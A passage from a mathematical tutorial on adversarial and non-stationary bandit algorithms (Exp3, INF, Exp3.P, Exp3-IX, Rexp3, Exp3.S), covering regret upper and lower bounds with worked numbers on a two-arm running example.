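1. Arm $i$'s share of the weight, $w_i/W_t$, is at most $p_{t,i}/(1-\gamma)$. Since every probability is at least $\gamma/K$, the exponent $\gamma\hat{x}_{t,i}/K$ is at most 1, and for such numbers $e^z \le 1 + z + (e-2)z^2$. Together these give
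$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \le 1 + \frac{\gamma/K}{1-\gamma}\sum_i p_{t,i}\hat{x}_{t,i} + \frac{(e-2)(\gamma/K)^2}{1-\gamma}\sum_i p_{t,i}\hat{x}_{t,i}^2 .$$
2. Only the drawn arm contributes to either sum. The first sum is exactly the reward $x_{t,I_t}$. The second is $x_{t,I_t}\hat{x}_{t,I_t}$, which is at most $\sum_i \hat{x}_{t,i}$.
3. Take logarithms, use $\ln(1+z)\le z$, and add up the rounds:
$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \le \frac{\gamma/K}{1-\gamma}\,G + \frac{(e-2)(\gamma/K)^2}{1-\gamma}\sum_i\hat{G}_i .$$
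4. The total weight is at least the weight of any one arm $j$, and $W_1 = K$, so the same logarithm is at least $\frac{\gamma}{K}\hat{G}_j - \ln K$.
5. Put the two together and rearrange:
$$G \ge (1-\gamma)\,\hat{G}_j - \frac{K\ln K}{\gamma} - (e-2)\frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_i \hat{G}_i .$$
6. Average over the learner's draws. The estimates are unbiased, so each $\hat{G}_i$ turns into $G_i$, and the $K$ totals add up to at most $K G_{\max}$. With $j$ as the best arm,
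$$G_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[G] \le (e-1)\,\gamma\, G_{\max} + \frac{K\ln K}{\gamma}.$$

The proof treats rewards as numbers between 0 and 1 and assumes no distribution over them. Step 6 averages only over the learner's random draws, whose probabilities the learner set. The proof doesn't rely on a mean reward, so it still holds when rewards change.

The first term on the right is the cost of the uniform pulls and of noise in the estimates, and it grows with γ. The second is the cost of learning slowly, and it shrinks with γ. Since $G_{\max}$ is at most $T$, the best compromise is $\gamma = \sqrt{K\ln K/((e-1)T)}$, or 1 if that is smaller, and the bound becomes

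$$G_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[G] \le 2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}.$$

With full information, where the learner sees all K rewards after every round, the corresponding regret bound is of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Bandit feedback therefore increases the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$.

This choice of γ requires knowing $T$. When $T$ is unknown, Auer and colleagues restart Exp3 with larger and larger guesses of the best arm's total reward, which raises the leading constant to 10.5. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi get a better bound with a version that uses losses (1 minus the reward) and no mixing. It needs no forced exploration because arms the learner did not pull get a favourable loss estimate of 0, and a favoured arm loses weight as soon as it starts giving low rewards. Their bound is $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$ when $T$ is known, and $2\sqrt{TK\ln K}$ when it is not, with a step size that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$. *Fast EXP3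 Algorithms* (2025) gives ways to run Exp3 in constant expected time per round, regardless of the number of arms, while keeping the constant of 2 in the bound.

### The bound on the running example

With K = 2 and T = 20,000, the recommended γ is about 0.0064 and the regret bound is about 440, compared with about 235 for the loss version. Each fixed arm has an expected total reward of 10,000, so Exp3 earns at least about 9,560 on average, however the adversary orders the same rewards.

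Since the best sequence earns 14,000, the guarantee still allows a dynamic regret of 4,440.

Exp3's actual performance here is not much better. Because the estimates are unbiased, the average of $\ln(w_1/w_2)$ is exactly $\gamma/K$ times arm 1's lead in total reward. By round 10,000 that lead is 4,000 and the average log-ratio is about 12.7, so Exp3 picks arm 2 with a probability little above the guaranteed 0.003. After the change the lead shrinks by 0.4 per round and reaches zero at round 20,000, when the run ends. Random variation can move the crossing by thousands of rounds either way, because each successful pull of arm 2 nearly triples its weight. Allowing for that variation, a rough calculation puts the dynamic regret at around 3,700, which is worse than UCB1's 3,050. The loss version usually leaves arm 1 sooner, but its theorem doesn't guarantee this. To compete with the sequence that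 switches arms once, a learner needs a variant such as Exp3.S or Exp3 with restarts.

### No algorithm does much better in the worst case

Auer and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm, any K and any T, some choice of rewards makes the expected regret at least $\frac{1}{20}\min(\sqrt{KT},\,T)$. The proof of this lower bound draws the rewards from fixed distributions. One hidden arm gives a reward of 1 with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, and every other arm gives a reward of 1 with probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2$.

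A learner with T pulls to spread over K arms gives some arm no more than $T/K$ of them. Detecting an advantage of ε takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls, so if ε is around $\sqrt{K/T}$ the learner may never notice that arm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi make this precise with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small ε their lemma amounts to this: for at least one position of the hidden arm, the regret is at least about

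$$T\varepsilon\left(1 - \frac{1}{K} - \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{K}}\right).$$

The bracket reflects what the learner still does not know after T rounds. Setting $\varepsilon = \frac12(1-\frac1K)\sqrt{K/T}$ maximizes the expression, giving $\frac14(1-\frac1K)^2\sqrt{KT}$. For the running example's K and T this is only 12.5, far below the upper bound of 235. However, both bounds grow as $\sqrt{T}$, and their order in K differs only by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$.

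So in the worst case, static regret is hardly larger when an adversary can choose any rewards than when every arm has a fixed distribution. But Exp3 can do worse than UCB1 on easy problems. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the rest always give 0, UCB1's regret is logarithmic, but Audibert and Bubeck point out in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* that Exp3's regret is of order at least $\sqrt{KT}$.

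### Removing the logarithm

That 2009 paper also closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds with an algorithm called INF, the "implicitly normalized forecaster". Exp3 makes an arm's probability proportional to an exponential of its estimated total. INF sets $p_i = \psi(\hat{G}_i - C)$, where $C$ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. $C$ always lies a little above the largest estimated total, so an arm's probability depends on how far it seems to have fallen behind. An exponential $\psi$ gives Exp3. The useful choice is a power, $\psi(x) = (\eta/(-x))^q$ with $q > 1$, sometimes plus a small constant.

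The case $q = 2$ shows how INF removes the logarithm from Exp3's regret. When an arm's estimated total changes, its probability $p$ moves by an amount proportional to $p$ in Exp3 and to $p^{3/2}$ in INF, so in INF an unlikely arm's probability changes less in response to the huge estimates that such arms produce. The regret's noise term is then about $\sum_i\sqrt{p_i}\le\sqrt{K}$ per round, compared with $K$ in Exp3. The term for starting with equal probabilities rises from $\ln K$ to about $\sqrt{K}$. The regret is of the order of the square root of the product of $T$ and these two terms, which is $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$ for Exp3 and $\sqrt{TK}$ for INF.

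The gain was theoretical at first, because Audibert and Bubeck's best constant was 15, and with that constant INF's bound is smaller than $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$ only when there are more than a hundred trillion arms. Later analyses brought the constant below 3, and Tsallis-INF, which builds on INF, also handles stochastic rewards well.

### Average regret and the regret of a single run

All of these bounds are on pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the arm that is best in expectation. An oblivious adversary fixes the table of rewards in advance, so the best arm is the same in every run and pseudo-regret equals expected regret. An adaptive adversary can make the best arm depend on the learner's random draws, and expected regret can then exceed pseudo-regret.

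Suppose the adversary sees which of two arms the learner pulls in round 1, then pays 1 on the other arm and 0 on the pulled arm in every later round. A learner that chooses by a fair coin toss in all 20,000 rounds earns about 10,000. Each arm is the good one in half of the runs, so each arm's expected total is also about 10,000, and the pseudo-regret is zero. In every run, however, one arm's total is at least 19,999, and the learner misses about half of it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi write that pseudo-regret has no natural interpretation unless the adversary is oblivious.

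Even with an oblivious adversary, the regret in a single run can be much larger than the average regret. Step 5 of the proof holds in every run, but it compares the learner with the *estimated* total of the best arm. Step 6 removes the error in that estimate only by averaging over runs, so the error remains in any single run. In each round, the estimate for an arm with probability $p$ has a variance of up to about $1/p$. With Exp3's mixing, $p$ can be as low as order $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the variances can add up to order $T^{3/2}$ over the run and the regret can be as large as order $T^{3/4}$. At T = 20,000 that is roughly 1,700, several times the bound on the average regret.

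Dropping the mixing makes this worse, because $p$ can then become tiny. Pogodin (2019) showed that the regret of algorithms in the same family typically has variance of order $T^2$ unless the algorithm adapts its tuning. With variance that large, the regret of a single run can differ from its average by a fixed fraction of $T$.

### Exp3.P and Exp3-IX

Both of the usual repairs bias the estimates on purpose. Exp3.P, also by Auer and colleagues, adds a bonus to every arm in every round, whether or not the learner drew it. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's version, the estimate is

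$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = \frac{x_{t,i}\,\mathbf{1}\{I_t = i\} + \beta}{p_{t,i}},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{I_t = i\}$ is 1 if the learner drew arm $i$ and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\beta/p_{t,i}$ is largest for the arms the learner draws least, whose estimates are the least reliable. With probability at least $1-\delta$, an arm's true total is at most its estimated total plus $\ln(1/\delta)/\beta$. This is UCB1's optimism again, except that the uncertainty comes from the learner's own draws instead of from random rewards.

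With suitable tuning, the realised regret is at most $5.15\sqrt{TK\ln(K/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, even against adaptive adversaries. For K = 2, T = 20,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 2,370. Under a slightly different tuning, the realised regret averaged over runs is at most about 1,100.

Exp3.P keeps Exp3's uniform pulls, and if most arms are bad, those pulls lose reward at a steady rate for the whole run. Many researchers believed that no high-probability guarantee could do without them. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed otherwise with Exp3-IX, for "implicit exploration". It works on losses $\ell_{t,i} = 1 - x_{t,i}$ and adds a small γ to the denominator:

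$$\tilde{\ell}_{t,i} = \frac{\ell_{t,i}}{p_{t,i}+\gamma}\,\mathbf{1}\{I_t = i\}.$$

No estimate can now exceed $1/\gamma$. In the running example, Neu's tuning makes $\gamma$ about 0.003, so a loss of 1 from an arm drawn with probability 0.001 is estimated as about 254 instead of 1,000. Because the loss estimates are too low on average, the algorithm errs in favour of arms it rarely draws, and it needs no forced pulls.

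The proof that this is enough takes a few lines:

1. Let $\hat{\ell}_{t,i}$ be the unbiased estimate, with γ left out. An elementary inequality gives $2\gamma\tilde{\ell}_{t,i} \le \ln(1+2\gamma\hat{\ell}_{t,i})$.
2. Take exponentials and average over the draw. The average of $\exp(2\gamma\tilde{\ell}_{t,i})$ is at most $1+2\gamma\ell_{t,i}$, which is at most $\exp(2\gamma\ell_{t,i})$.
3. Multiply over the rounds. The quantity $\exp\bigl(2\gamma\sum_t(\tilde{\ell}_{t,i}-\ell_{t,i})\bigr)$ has an average of at most 1, so it exceeds $K/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/K$.
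4. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no arm's estimated total loss exceeds its true total by more than $\ln(K/\delta)/(2\gamma)$.

The unbiased estimate has no such limit, since a single unlucky draw can add an arbitrarily large amount. With γ tuned for a given δ, Neu's bound is $2\sqrt{2}\sqrt{TK\ln(K/\delta)}$, or about 1,300 in the case where Exp3.P's was 2,370. Both are more than five times the bound of 235 on expected regret against an oblivious adversary.

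### The logarithm comes back against an adaptive adversary

INF removes $\ln K$ from the pseudo-regret bound against any adversary. Audibert and Bubeck (2010), in *Regret Bounds and Minimax Policies under Partial Monitoring*, also removed it from the bound on expected realised regret when the adversary is oblivious, and conjectured that this is impossible for adaptive adversaries. Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits*, proved that the logarithm is unavoidable in the adaptive case.

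Their adversary gives a small bonus of size about ε to $K/32$ arms chosen at random, and ends an arm's bonus once the learner has pulled that arm $4T/K$ times. The learner can therefore collect a bonus in at most $T/8$ rounds. An arm that still has its bonus at the end had it in all T rounds, so it beats the learner by an amount of order $\varepsilon T$. To keep the regret small, the learner would have to find all $K/32$ arms and use up their bonuses. The adversary sets ε to a small constant times $\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$, so $4T/K$ pulls of an arm provide evidence of only a small multiple of $\ln K$, which is too little to find all the arms reliably. For large K, at least one bonus remains with probability at least 3/4, and the expected regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$.

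The best achievable orders, for small δ and long runs, are then as follows.

| Measure | Oblivious adversary | Adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-regret | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| Expected realised regret | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ |
| Realised regret, exceeded with probability at most δ | $\sqrt{KT\ln(1/\delta)}$ | $\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$ |

The extra logarithm is negligible with two arms, but with a thousand arms and δ = 0.01 it multiplies the bound in the last row by about 1.6. Adaptivity therefore adds little to static regret, though static regret is harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary.

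## How much regret changing rewards force on any algorithm

UCB1 and Exp3 each lose more than 3,000 on the running example, out of a best possible total of 14,000. A better algorithm would lose less, but the changing rewards make some loss unavoidable. Besbes and colleagues determined how large this loss is when the learner can rely only on a variation budget V, which limits how much the means move in total. For every algorithm, some sequence of means within this budget forces a dynamic regret of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

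### Hiding a better arm in every block

The proof reuses the construction behind the $\sqrt{KT}$ lower bound, in which one arm is better than the rest by too little for the learner to find it in time. Here the adversary repeatedly changes which arm is best without telling the learner.

1. Cut the run into $T/H$ blocks of $H$ rounds. For each block, the adversary picks one arm at random, independently of all its other picks. That arm gives a reward of 1 with probability $\frac12+\varepsilon$ throughout the block, and every other arm does so with probability $\frac12$.
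2. Since the picks are independent, the learner's earlier observations are useless in a new block. It faces $T/H$ separate problems, each with fixed means.
3. Compare a block with one in which no arm is better. If the learner would pull an arm $N$ times in the second case, making that arm the better one adds at most about $H\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ pulls. The $N$s of the K arms add up to $H$, so the hidden arm gets at most about $H/K + H\varepsilon\sqrt{H/K}$ pulls, averaged over which arm it is. Every other pull loses ε, and the regret in the block is at least about
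$$H\varepsilon\left(1-\frac1K-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac HK}\right).$$
4. Set $\varepsilon = \frac14\sqrt{K/H}$. The bracket is then at least $\frac14$, and the regret in the block is at least about $\sqrt{KH}/16$.
5. Over all $T/H$ blocks the regret is at least about $\frac{T}{16}\sqrt{K/H}$. Shorter blocks make it larger, so the adversary wants them as short as the variation budget allows.
6. Where two blocks meet, one arm may fall by ε and another rise by ε, which counts as a movement of ε. The total movement is at most $\varepsilon T/H$, and this equals V when $H = K^{1/3}\,(T/4V)^{2/3}$.
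7. Putting this $H$ into step 5 gives a regret of at least about $0.1\,(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

The argument still works if the learner knows V, ε and the block boundaries, because only the adversary's picks need to stay secret. The adversary can make them all before play begins. Besbes and colleagues state the theorem for V between $1/K$ and $T/K$, and they show that restarting Exp3 at regular intervals matches the bound's order apart from a small logarithmic factor in K. The minimax order is therefore $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to that factor.

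In the running example (K = 2, T = 20,000, V = 0.8), the adversary uses about 47 blocks of 428 rounds, and the better arm's mean reward is only 0.017 higher. The learner loses about 1.8 per block, or 85 in total. Without its constant factor, the regret bound is about 860, about ten times as much.

### One large change and many small ones

If we limit the means to L changes, instead of limiting the size of the changes, the adversary can use the same construction with L + 1 blocks of $T/(L+1)$ rounds each and force regret of order $\sqrt{(L+1)KT}$. Garivier and Moulines had proved only order $\sqrt{T}$ for this case. *A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2019) added the dependence on K and on the number of stationary stretches, with a constant of about 0.08. Exp3.S, the variant of Exp3 for switching comparisons, achieves regret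 of this order up to logarithmic factors.

For K = 2 and T = 20,000, the orders are as follows, with all constants set to 1.

| What the learner can rely on | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The means never change | $\sqrt{KT}$ | 200 |
| The means change at most once | $\sqrt{2KT}$ | 280 |
| The means move by at most 0.8 in total | $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 860 |

The running example satisfies both the second and the third condition. The third is weaker, because a total movement of 0.8 could come from a single drop or from dozens of small shifts, and a learner that knows only V has to allow for the small shifts.

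Smaller changes force more regret for the same budget. Suppose a change makes a new arm better than the others by ε. The learner needs on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ pulls to find it and loses about ε on each, so the change adds about $K/\varepsilon$ to its regret. The change uses ε of the budget, so the regret per unit of budget is about $K/\varepsilon^2$, and halving the size of the changes quadruples it.

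The number of rounds limits how much regret the changes can force. A budget of V allows $V/\varepsilon$ changes of size ε, and each needs about $K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to cause its full regret. Together they take up all T rounds when $\varepsilon = (KV/T)^{1/3}$, which is about 0.043 here. If the changes are smaller than that, the learner can ignore them and lose at most ε per round. The total regret is then about 10 for two changes of 0.4, 160 for eight of 0.1, 860 for nineteen of 0.043, and only 200 for eighty of 0.01. (The proof above uses 47 changes instead of 19 because its choice of ε includes a factor of $\frac14$.) These figures leave out the regret from noticing that a neglected arm has improved, which is the main source of regret for a large change.

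Bounds based on the number of changes are very loose when the means drift. If arm 1 in the running example falls in 19,999 tiny steps, $\sqrt{(L+1)KT}$ is about 28,000, more than the total reward available, while the bound based on V is still of order 860.

### A comparison between static and dynamic regret

The two orders are equal when the number of stationary stretches is $K^{-1/3}V^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, or about 19 in this example. Chen and colleagues found the same threshold when they varied the comparison instead of the environment. Their learner knows V and competes with the best sequence of arms that switches at most S times. In the notation used here, the minimax regret is, up to logarithms,

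$$\begin{cases}\sqrt{(S+1)KT} & \text{if } S+1 \le K^{-1/3}V^{2/3}T^{1/3},\\ (KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3} & \text{if } S+1 \text{ is larger.}\end{cases}$$

With V = 0.8, the order of the regret rises from 200 for no switches to 280 for one, 450 for four and 630 for nine, and levels off at 860 from about 18 switches onwards. Below about 18 switches, V has no effect on the order, because the adversary can hide a better arm in each of the S + 1 blocks without using the whole budget V. Above that, extra switches don't raise the order of the reference sequence's gain, because the means change too little.

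The adversarial order $\sqrt{T}$ and the drifting-rewards order $T^{2/3}$ are therefore two ends of the same scale.

The formula shows how regret grows but is a poor guide to its actual size. For S = 1 in the running example, Chen and colleagues' lower bound is about 4 and their upper bound is about 4,800.

Their algorithm needs S as an input, which is awkward because S affects only the benchmark used to measure regret, not the rewards. They left open whether one algorithm could do without it. Mengxiao Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, has since proved that a single algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt{(S+1)KT}$ for every S, up to logarithms, if the adversary is oblivious.

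### Drift that is gentler than the worst case

A variation budget allows rewards to follow very jagged paths, and the proof uses such a path. The adversary's blocks have length of order $T^{2/3}$, so their number grows with the length of the run, as about $T^{1/3}$. Real drift may not become more jagged just because the learner plays for longer.

Suk (2024), in *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, assumes that each arm's gap to the best arm is a smooth function of the fraction of the run that has passed. A number β measures the smoothness. For β = 1 the gap has a limited slope, and for β = 2 the slope itself changes at a limited rate. With K and the limits held fixed, the minimax regret is of order

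$$T^{(\beta+1)/(2\beta+1)}.$$

The unavoidable regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ for β = 1, $T^{3/5}$ for β = 2, and close to $\sqrt T$ for large β. At T = 20,000 these powers are about 740, 380 and 140. Ruling out sudden jumps therefore doesn't lower the order by itself, since β = 1 already excludes them and the order is still $T^{2/3}$. Changes that all arms share add no regret in this model, because they don't change the gaps between arms.

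Besbes and colleagues simulated two arms whose means follow opposite sine waves, with V = 3, and ran a retuned Exp3.S for up to 300 million rounds. Regret grew as $T^{0.68}$, close to the theoretical $T^{2/3}$. When they let V grow as $\sqrt T$, they measured an exponent of 0.81, close to the theoretical 0.83. But sine waves are very smooth, and Suk reports that earlier work by Jia and colleagues had reached order $T^{3/5}$ for two arms with rewards this smooth. The measured exponent probably reflects the algorithm's tuning. The algorithm makes about $T^{2/3}$ random pulls to guard against the worst path with that V, and it loses reward on them even when the path is easy.

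### When regret must grow in proportion to T

If $V = cT$ for a constant $c$, then $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ becomes $(Kc)^{1/3}\,T$, which is linear in $T$. The damaging size of change, $(KV/T)^{1/3}$, no longer shrinks as the run gets longer. With two arms and an average movement of 0.001 per round, it is about 0.13 whether the run has 20,000 rounds or 20 million. The adversary can keep replacing the best arm every hundred or so rounds, and the learner never makes up for the reward it loses while searching.

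The theorem shows only that some environment with this much movement forces this much regret. *Adapting to a Changing Environment* (Slivkins and Upfal, 2008) showed that regret is also linear for a natural process with no adversary. Each arm's mean follows its own random walk between 0 and 1, changing every round by a normally distributed step with standard deviation σ and reflecting at the ends. The learner even sees an arm's exact current mean whenever it pulls that arm.

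The means of K arms are spread over the interval from 0 to 1, so the best two are within σ/4 of each other with probability of order Kσ. When they are, either one may be ahead by σ/4 in the next round, with a probability that doesn't shrink with σ, and no learner can tell in advance which. Any learner therefore loses an amount of order σ with probability of order Kσ, an average loss of order $K\sigma^2$ per round for as long as it plays.

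Linear regret can still be small. With K = 2 and σ = 0.01, $K\sigma^2$ is 0.0002 per round, or 4 over 20,000 rounds. For a learner that sees only rewards, Slivkins and Upfal gave an algorithm with regret of order Kσ per round, up to logarithmic factors, which is 400 over the run. The means move by about 226 in total, and the worst-case regret for a variation budget of that size is of order 5,700. The random walk causes less regret than this because its changes, though large in total, are not chosen to hurt the learner.

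### What changes cost when rewards have no noise

In the lower bound of Besbes and colleagues, the learner fails because random rewards hide a small gap. Regret can grow even when there is little noise. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) proved in *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* that regret under bandit feedback still grows with T even if the number of changes, V and the total variance of the rewards all stay constant. If the learner sees every arm's reward in every round, constant regret is possible when the number of changes and the total variance are constant. The growth under bandit feedback must therefore come from not seeing the rewards of the arms the learner doesn't choose.

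Xiaojin Zhang, in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates the two costs. Let Q be an upper bound on the total noise, where each round contributes the largest variance of any arm's reward. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, Q is at most $T/4$. If the learner knows Q and V, the minimax dynamic regret is, within a factor of $\log(KT)$,

$$\min\Bigl\{T,\;\; K+\sqrt{KQ}+(KQVT)^{1/3}+\sqrt{KT}\,\min\{V,\sqrt V\}\Bigr\}.$$

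The first term inside the sum is the regret from trying every arm once, and $\sqrt{KQ}$ is the regret from telling fixed arms apart through noise. The third term is the regret from tracking moving means through noise, and at maximum noise it again has order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The last term, which doesn't contain $Q$, is the regret from monitoring arms that might have improved.

For the budgets of the running example, the terms come to this, again with constants of 1:

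| Standard deviation of rewards | Q | $\sqrt{KQ}$ | $(KQVT)^{1/3}$ | Monitoring | Sum, with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 100 | 543 | 160 | 805 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 10 | 117 | 160 | 289 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 162 |

Cutting the noise to a tenth removes most of the regret, but after that monitoring is the largest term and further cuts barely help.

The monitoring term arises even when rewards have no noise, so that one pull reveals an arm's mean exactly. Suppose arm 1 always gives ½ and the others give ½ − g, except that one of them may rise to ½ + g at an unknown round and stay there. Arm 1's rewards don't reveal whether this has happened, so the learner has to check the other arms. Pulling each of them once every $H$ rounds adds about $gKT/H$ to the regret in total. A rise can go unnoticed for up to $H$ rounds, which adds up to about $gH$. The sum is smallest when $H$ is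 about $\sqrt{KT}$, and it is then of order $g\sqrt{KT}$.

A small V limits g, so the term is $V\sqrt{KT}$ when V is below 1. The learner can pull every arm once and permanently drop any arm more than 2V behind the best, because the means cannot change enough for it to catch up. Each check of a remaining arm then adds at most 4V to the regret. With a larger V, there can be about V large rises instead of one, and the same balance gives $\sqrt{KVT}$.

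### The price of not being promised fixed means

A learner that knows V = 0 in a noise-free problem pulls each arm once, stays with the best and loses at most K. Without that promise it must keep checking, and the checks are wasted if nothing ever changes. Zhang computed the exchange rate for the example with one possible rise. Suppose the learner's regret is at most $r$ when nothing changes. For T at least 16K, its worst regret when one arm does rise is then at best of order

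$$\min\left\{gT,\;\; g\sqrt{(K-1)T}+\frac{g^2(K-1)T}{r+g(K-1)}\right\}.$$

With two arms, g = 0.4 and T = 20,000, a learner whose regret is 2 when the rewards don't change can have regret of about 1,400 when an arm rises. If its regret without a change is 10, the figure falls to about 360, and if it is 57, to about 110. Allowing more than 57 hardly reduces it further. Zhang also shows that a simple policy achieves this trade-off. In each round, it pulls a random other arm with a small fixed probability, until it finds one that has risen. The policy relies on knowing the possible rewards and that at most one arm will rise, so it is no use as a general algorithm. The theorem in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook gives a similar trade-off for noisy rewards, so the trade-off exists with or without noise.

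The lower bound needs no such knowledge, and it yields a general result. Let C be the factor by which a learner without a variation budget does worse than one that knows the true V. When nothing changes, the informed learner's regret is of order K, so the uninformed one's is at most about CK. By the trade-off, its regret after a rise is then at least of order $T/C$. The informed learner's regret in that case is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Hence $C\sqrt{KT}$ must be at least of order $T/C$, and C at least of order

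$$\left(\frac TK\right)^{1/4}.$$

For K = 2 this is 10 at T = 20,000 and about 32 at T = 2,000,000. Zhang proves a constant of only 1/128, so the loss is guaranteed only in extremely long runs. Even so, no algorithm can keep C bounded.

This penalty arises when rewards have little noise. With noise at its maximum, even a learner that knows the means are fixed has a minimax regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, which already allows enough pulls to check the other arms. Suk credits work from 2018 and 2019 with the first algorithms that reach the optimal order for L changes without knowing L. When there is little noise and the learner is not told the budgets, the best achievable regret is still unknown.

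## Forgetting old observations: restarts, windows and discounting

UCB1 lost about 3,050 on the running example because its average for arm 1 still contained thousands of rewards from before the change. A learner can avoid this by giving old rewards less weight, or none, but its estimates then become noisier because it averages over fewer rewards.

The gradual version of the running example illustrates the trade-off. Arm 1's mean falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over 20,000 rounds, or 0.00004 per round. Suppose the learner pulls arm 1 every round and estimates its current mean by averaging the last $n$ rewards. Those rewards are $n/2$ rounds old on average, so the estimate is too high by about $0.00002\,n$. It also has a random error with a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$.

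| Rewards averaged | Error from old data | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| 855 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.005 |

The two errors are equal when $n = (T/V)^{2/3}$, which is about 855 here. The same power of $T/V$ appears in every algorithm below that uses the variation budget $V$.

### Restarting Exp3

The crudest way to forget old observations is to discard them all and restart. Rexp3, introduced by Besbes and colleagues, splits the run into batches of $B$ rounds and runs Exp3 with fresh weights in each. Its regret bound comes from splitting the dynamic regret of each batch into a drift loss and a learning loss. The drift loss is the reward from playing the best arm in each round minus the reward from playing the best single arm throughout the batch. The learning loss is the reward of that single arm minus Rexp3's reward.

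1. The learning loss is Exp3's static regret over $B$ rounds, which is at most $2.63\sqrt{BK\ln K}$ even if the means move during the batch.
2. Let $V_j$ be the total movement of the means within batch $j$. The best single arm is then never more than $2V_j$ behind the best arm of the round. If some arm were ever further ahead than that, it would stay ahead for the whole batch, because neither arm's mean can move by more than $V_j$. It would then have been the best single arm itself.
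3. The drift loss in batch $j$ is therefore at most $2V_jB$. The movements $V_j$ add up to at most V, so the drift loss over the whole run is at most $2VB$.
4. With about $T/B$ batches, the dynamic regret is at most about
$$2.63\,T\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{B}} + 2VB.$$
5. Longer batches reduce the learning loss and increase the drift loss. The two are of the same order when $B = (K\ln K)^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then of order $(VK\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$.

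This bound matches the lower bound except for the factor $(\ln K)^{1/3}$, which disappears if INF replaces Exp3 inside the batches. Any algorithm with static regret of order $\sqrt T$ against arbitrary rewards could replace Exp3. The analysis compares Rexp3 with a single arm within each batch, but that arm can differ between batches, so a guarantee on static regret leads to one on dynamic regret.

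For the running example, the recommended batch length is 954 rounds, which gives 21 batches and a γ of about 0.029. The learning loss is at most 95 per batch, or about 2,000 in total, and the drift loss is at most 2 × 0.8 × 954, or about 1,530. These add up to a bound of about 3,500, which is only slightly better than the 4,000 lost by never leaving arm 1 and worse than UCB1's estimated 3,050.

The bound is loose because it allows for the worst path with that budget. Only batch 11 contains a change, and the best single arm of that batch loses 184 rather than 1,530. The learning loss is also smaller than its bound. A rough calculation puts it at a little over 50 per batch and the total dynamic regret at around 1,250, mostly from relearning the same thing 20 times. The bound becomes useful in longer runs. With T = 2,000,000 and the change still at the midpoint, it is about 76,000, compared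 with 400,000 for a single arm.

The tuning also determines how much Rexp3 explores. Exp3 with γ tuned for the whole run makes about 130 uniformly random draws in 20,000 rounds, and Rexp3 makes about 580. The number grows as $T^{2/3}$ for Rexp3 and as $\sqrt T$ for Exp3.

All of this requires a value for V. If the learner tunes Rexp3 to V but the means actually move by $V'$, the bound of Besbes and colleagues becomes proportional to

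$$(K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,\max\left\{V^{1/3},\ \frac{V'}{V^{2/3}}\right\}.$$

Guessing too low is worse than guessing too high, since a guess of one-eighth of the correct value quadruples the bound, while a guess of eight times the correct value doubles it.

### Returning weight to every arm: Exp3.S

Rexp3 discards good information along with bad, and Besbes and colleagues themselves call its abrupt restarts "somewhat clunky". Exp3.S, which Auer and colleagues introduced with the original Exp3, forgets a little in every round instead. It draws arms and estimates rewards exactly as Exp3 does, but its weight update has an extra term:

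$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma\,\hat x_{t,i}}{K}\right) + \frac{e\,\alpha}{K}\,W_t .$$

Here α is a small number, usually $1/T$. In every round, each arm receives the same small share of the total weight $W_t$, about 0.00007 in the running example.

The extra term stops an arm's weight from falling without limit relative to the others, as it can in plain Exp3. By round 10,000 of the running example, arm 2's weight in plain Exp3 is typically several hundred thousand times smaller than arm 1's, and it takes thousands of good rounds to catch up. In Exp3.S, arm 2's share of the total weight settles at around 1%, so it catches up only about 600 rounds after the change.

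Proving the regret bound takes two changes to the Exp3 proof, which tracked the growth of the total weight. If the reference sequence switches arms at most S times, it has at most S + 1 stretches, and we apply the argument to each one separately.

- At the start of a stretch, the new reference arm has at least about $1/(KT)$ of the total weight, thanks to the sharing. The $\ln K$ in Exp3's bound therefore becomes $\ln(KT)$, once for each stretch.
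- The sharing makes the total weight grow a little faster. Over the whole run this adds at most $eK/\gamma$ to the regret.

The switching regret is then at most

$$(e-1)\,\gamma T + \frac{K\bigl((S+1)\ln(KT)+e\bigr)}{\gamma}.$$

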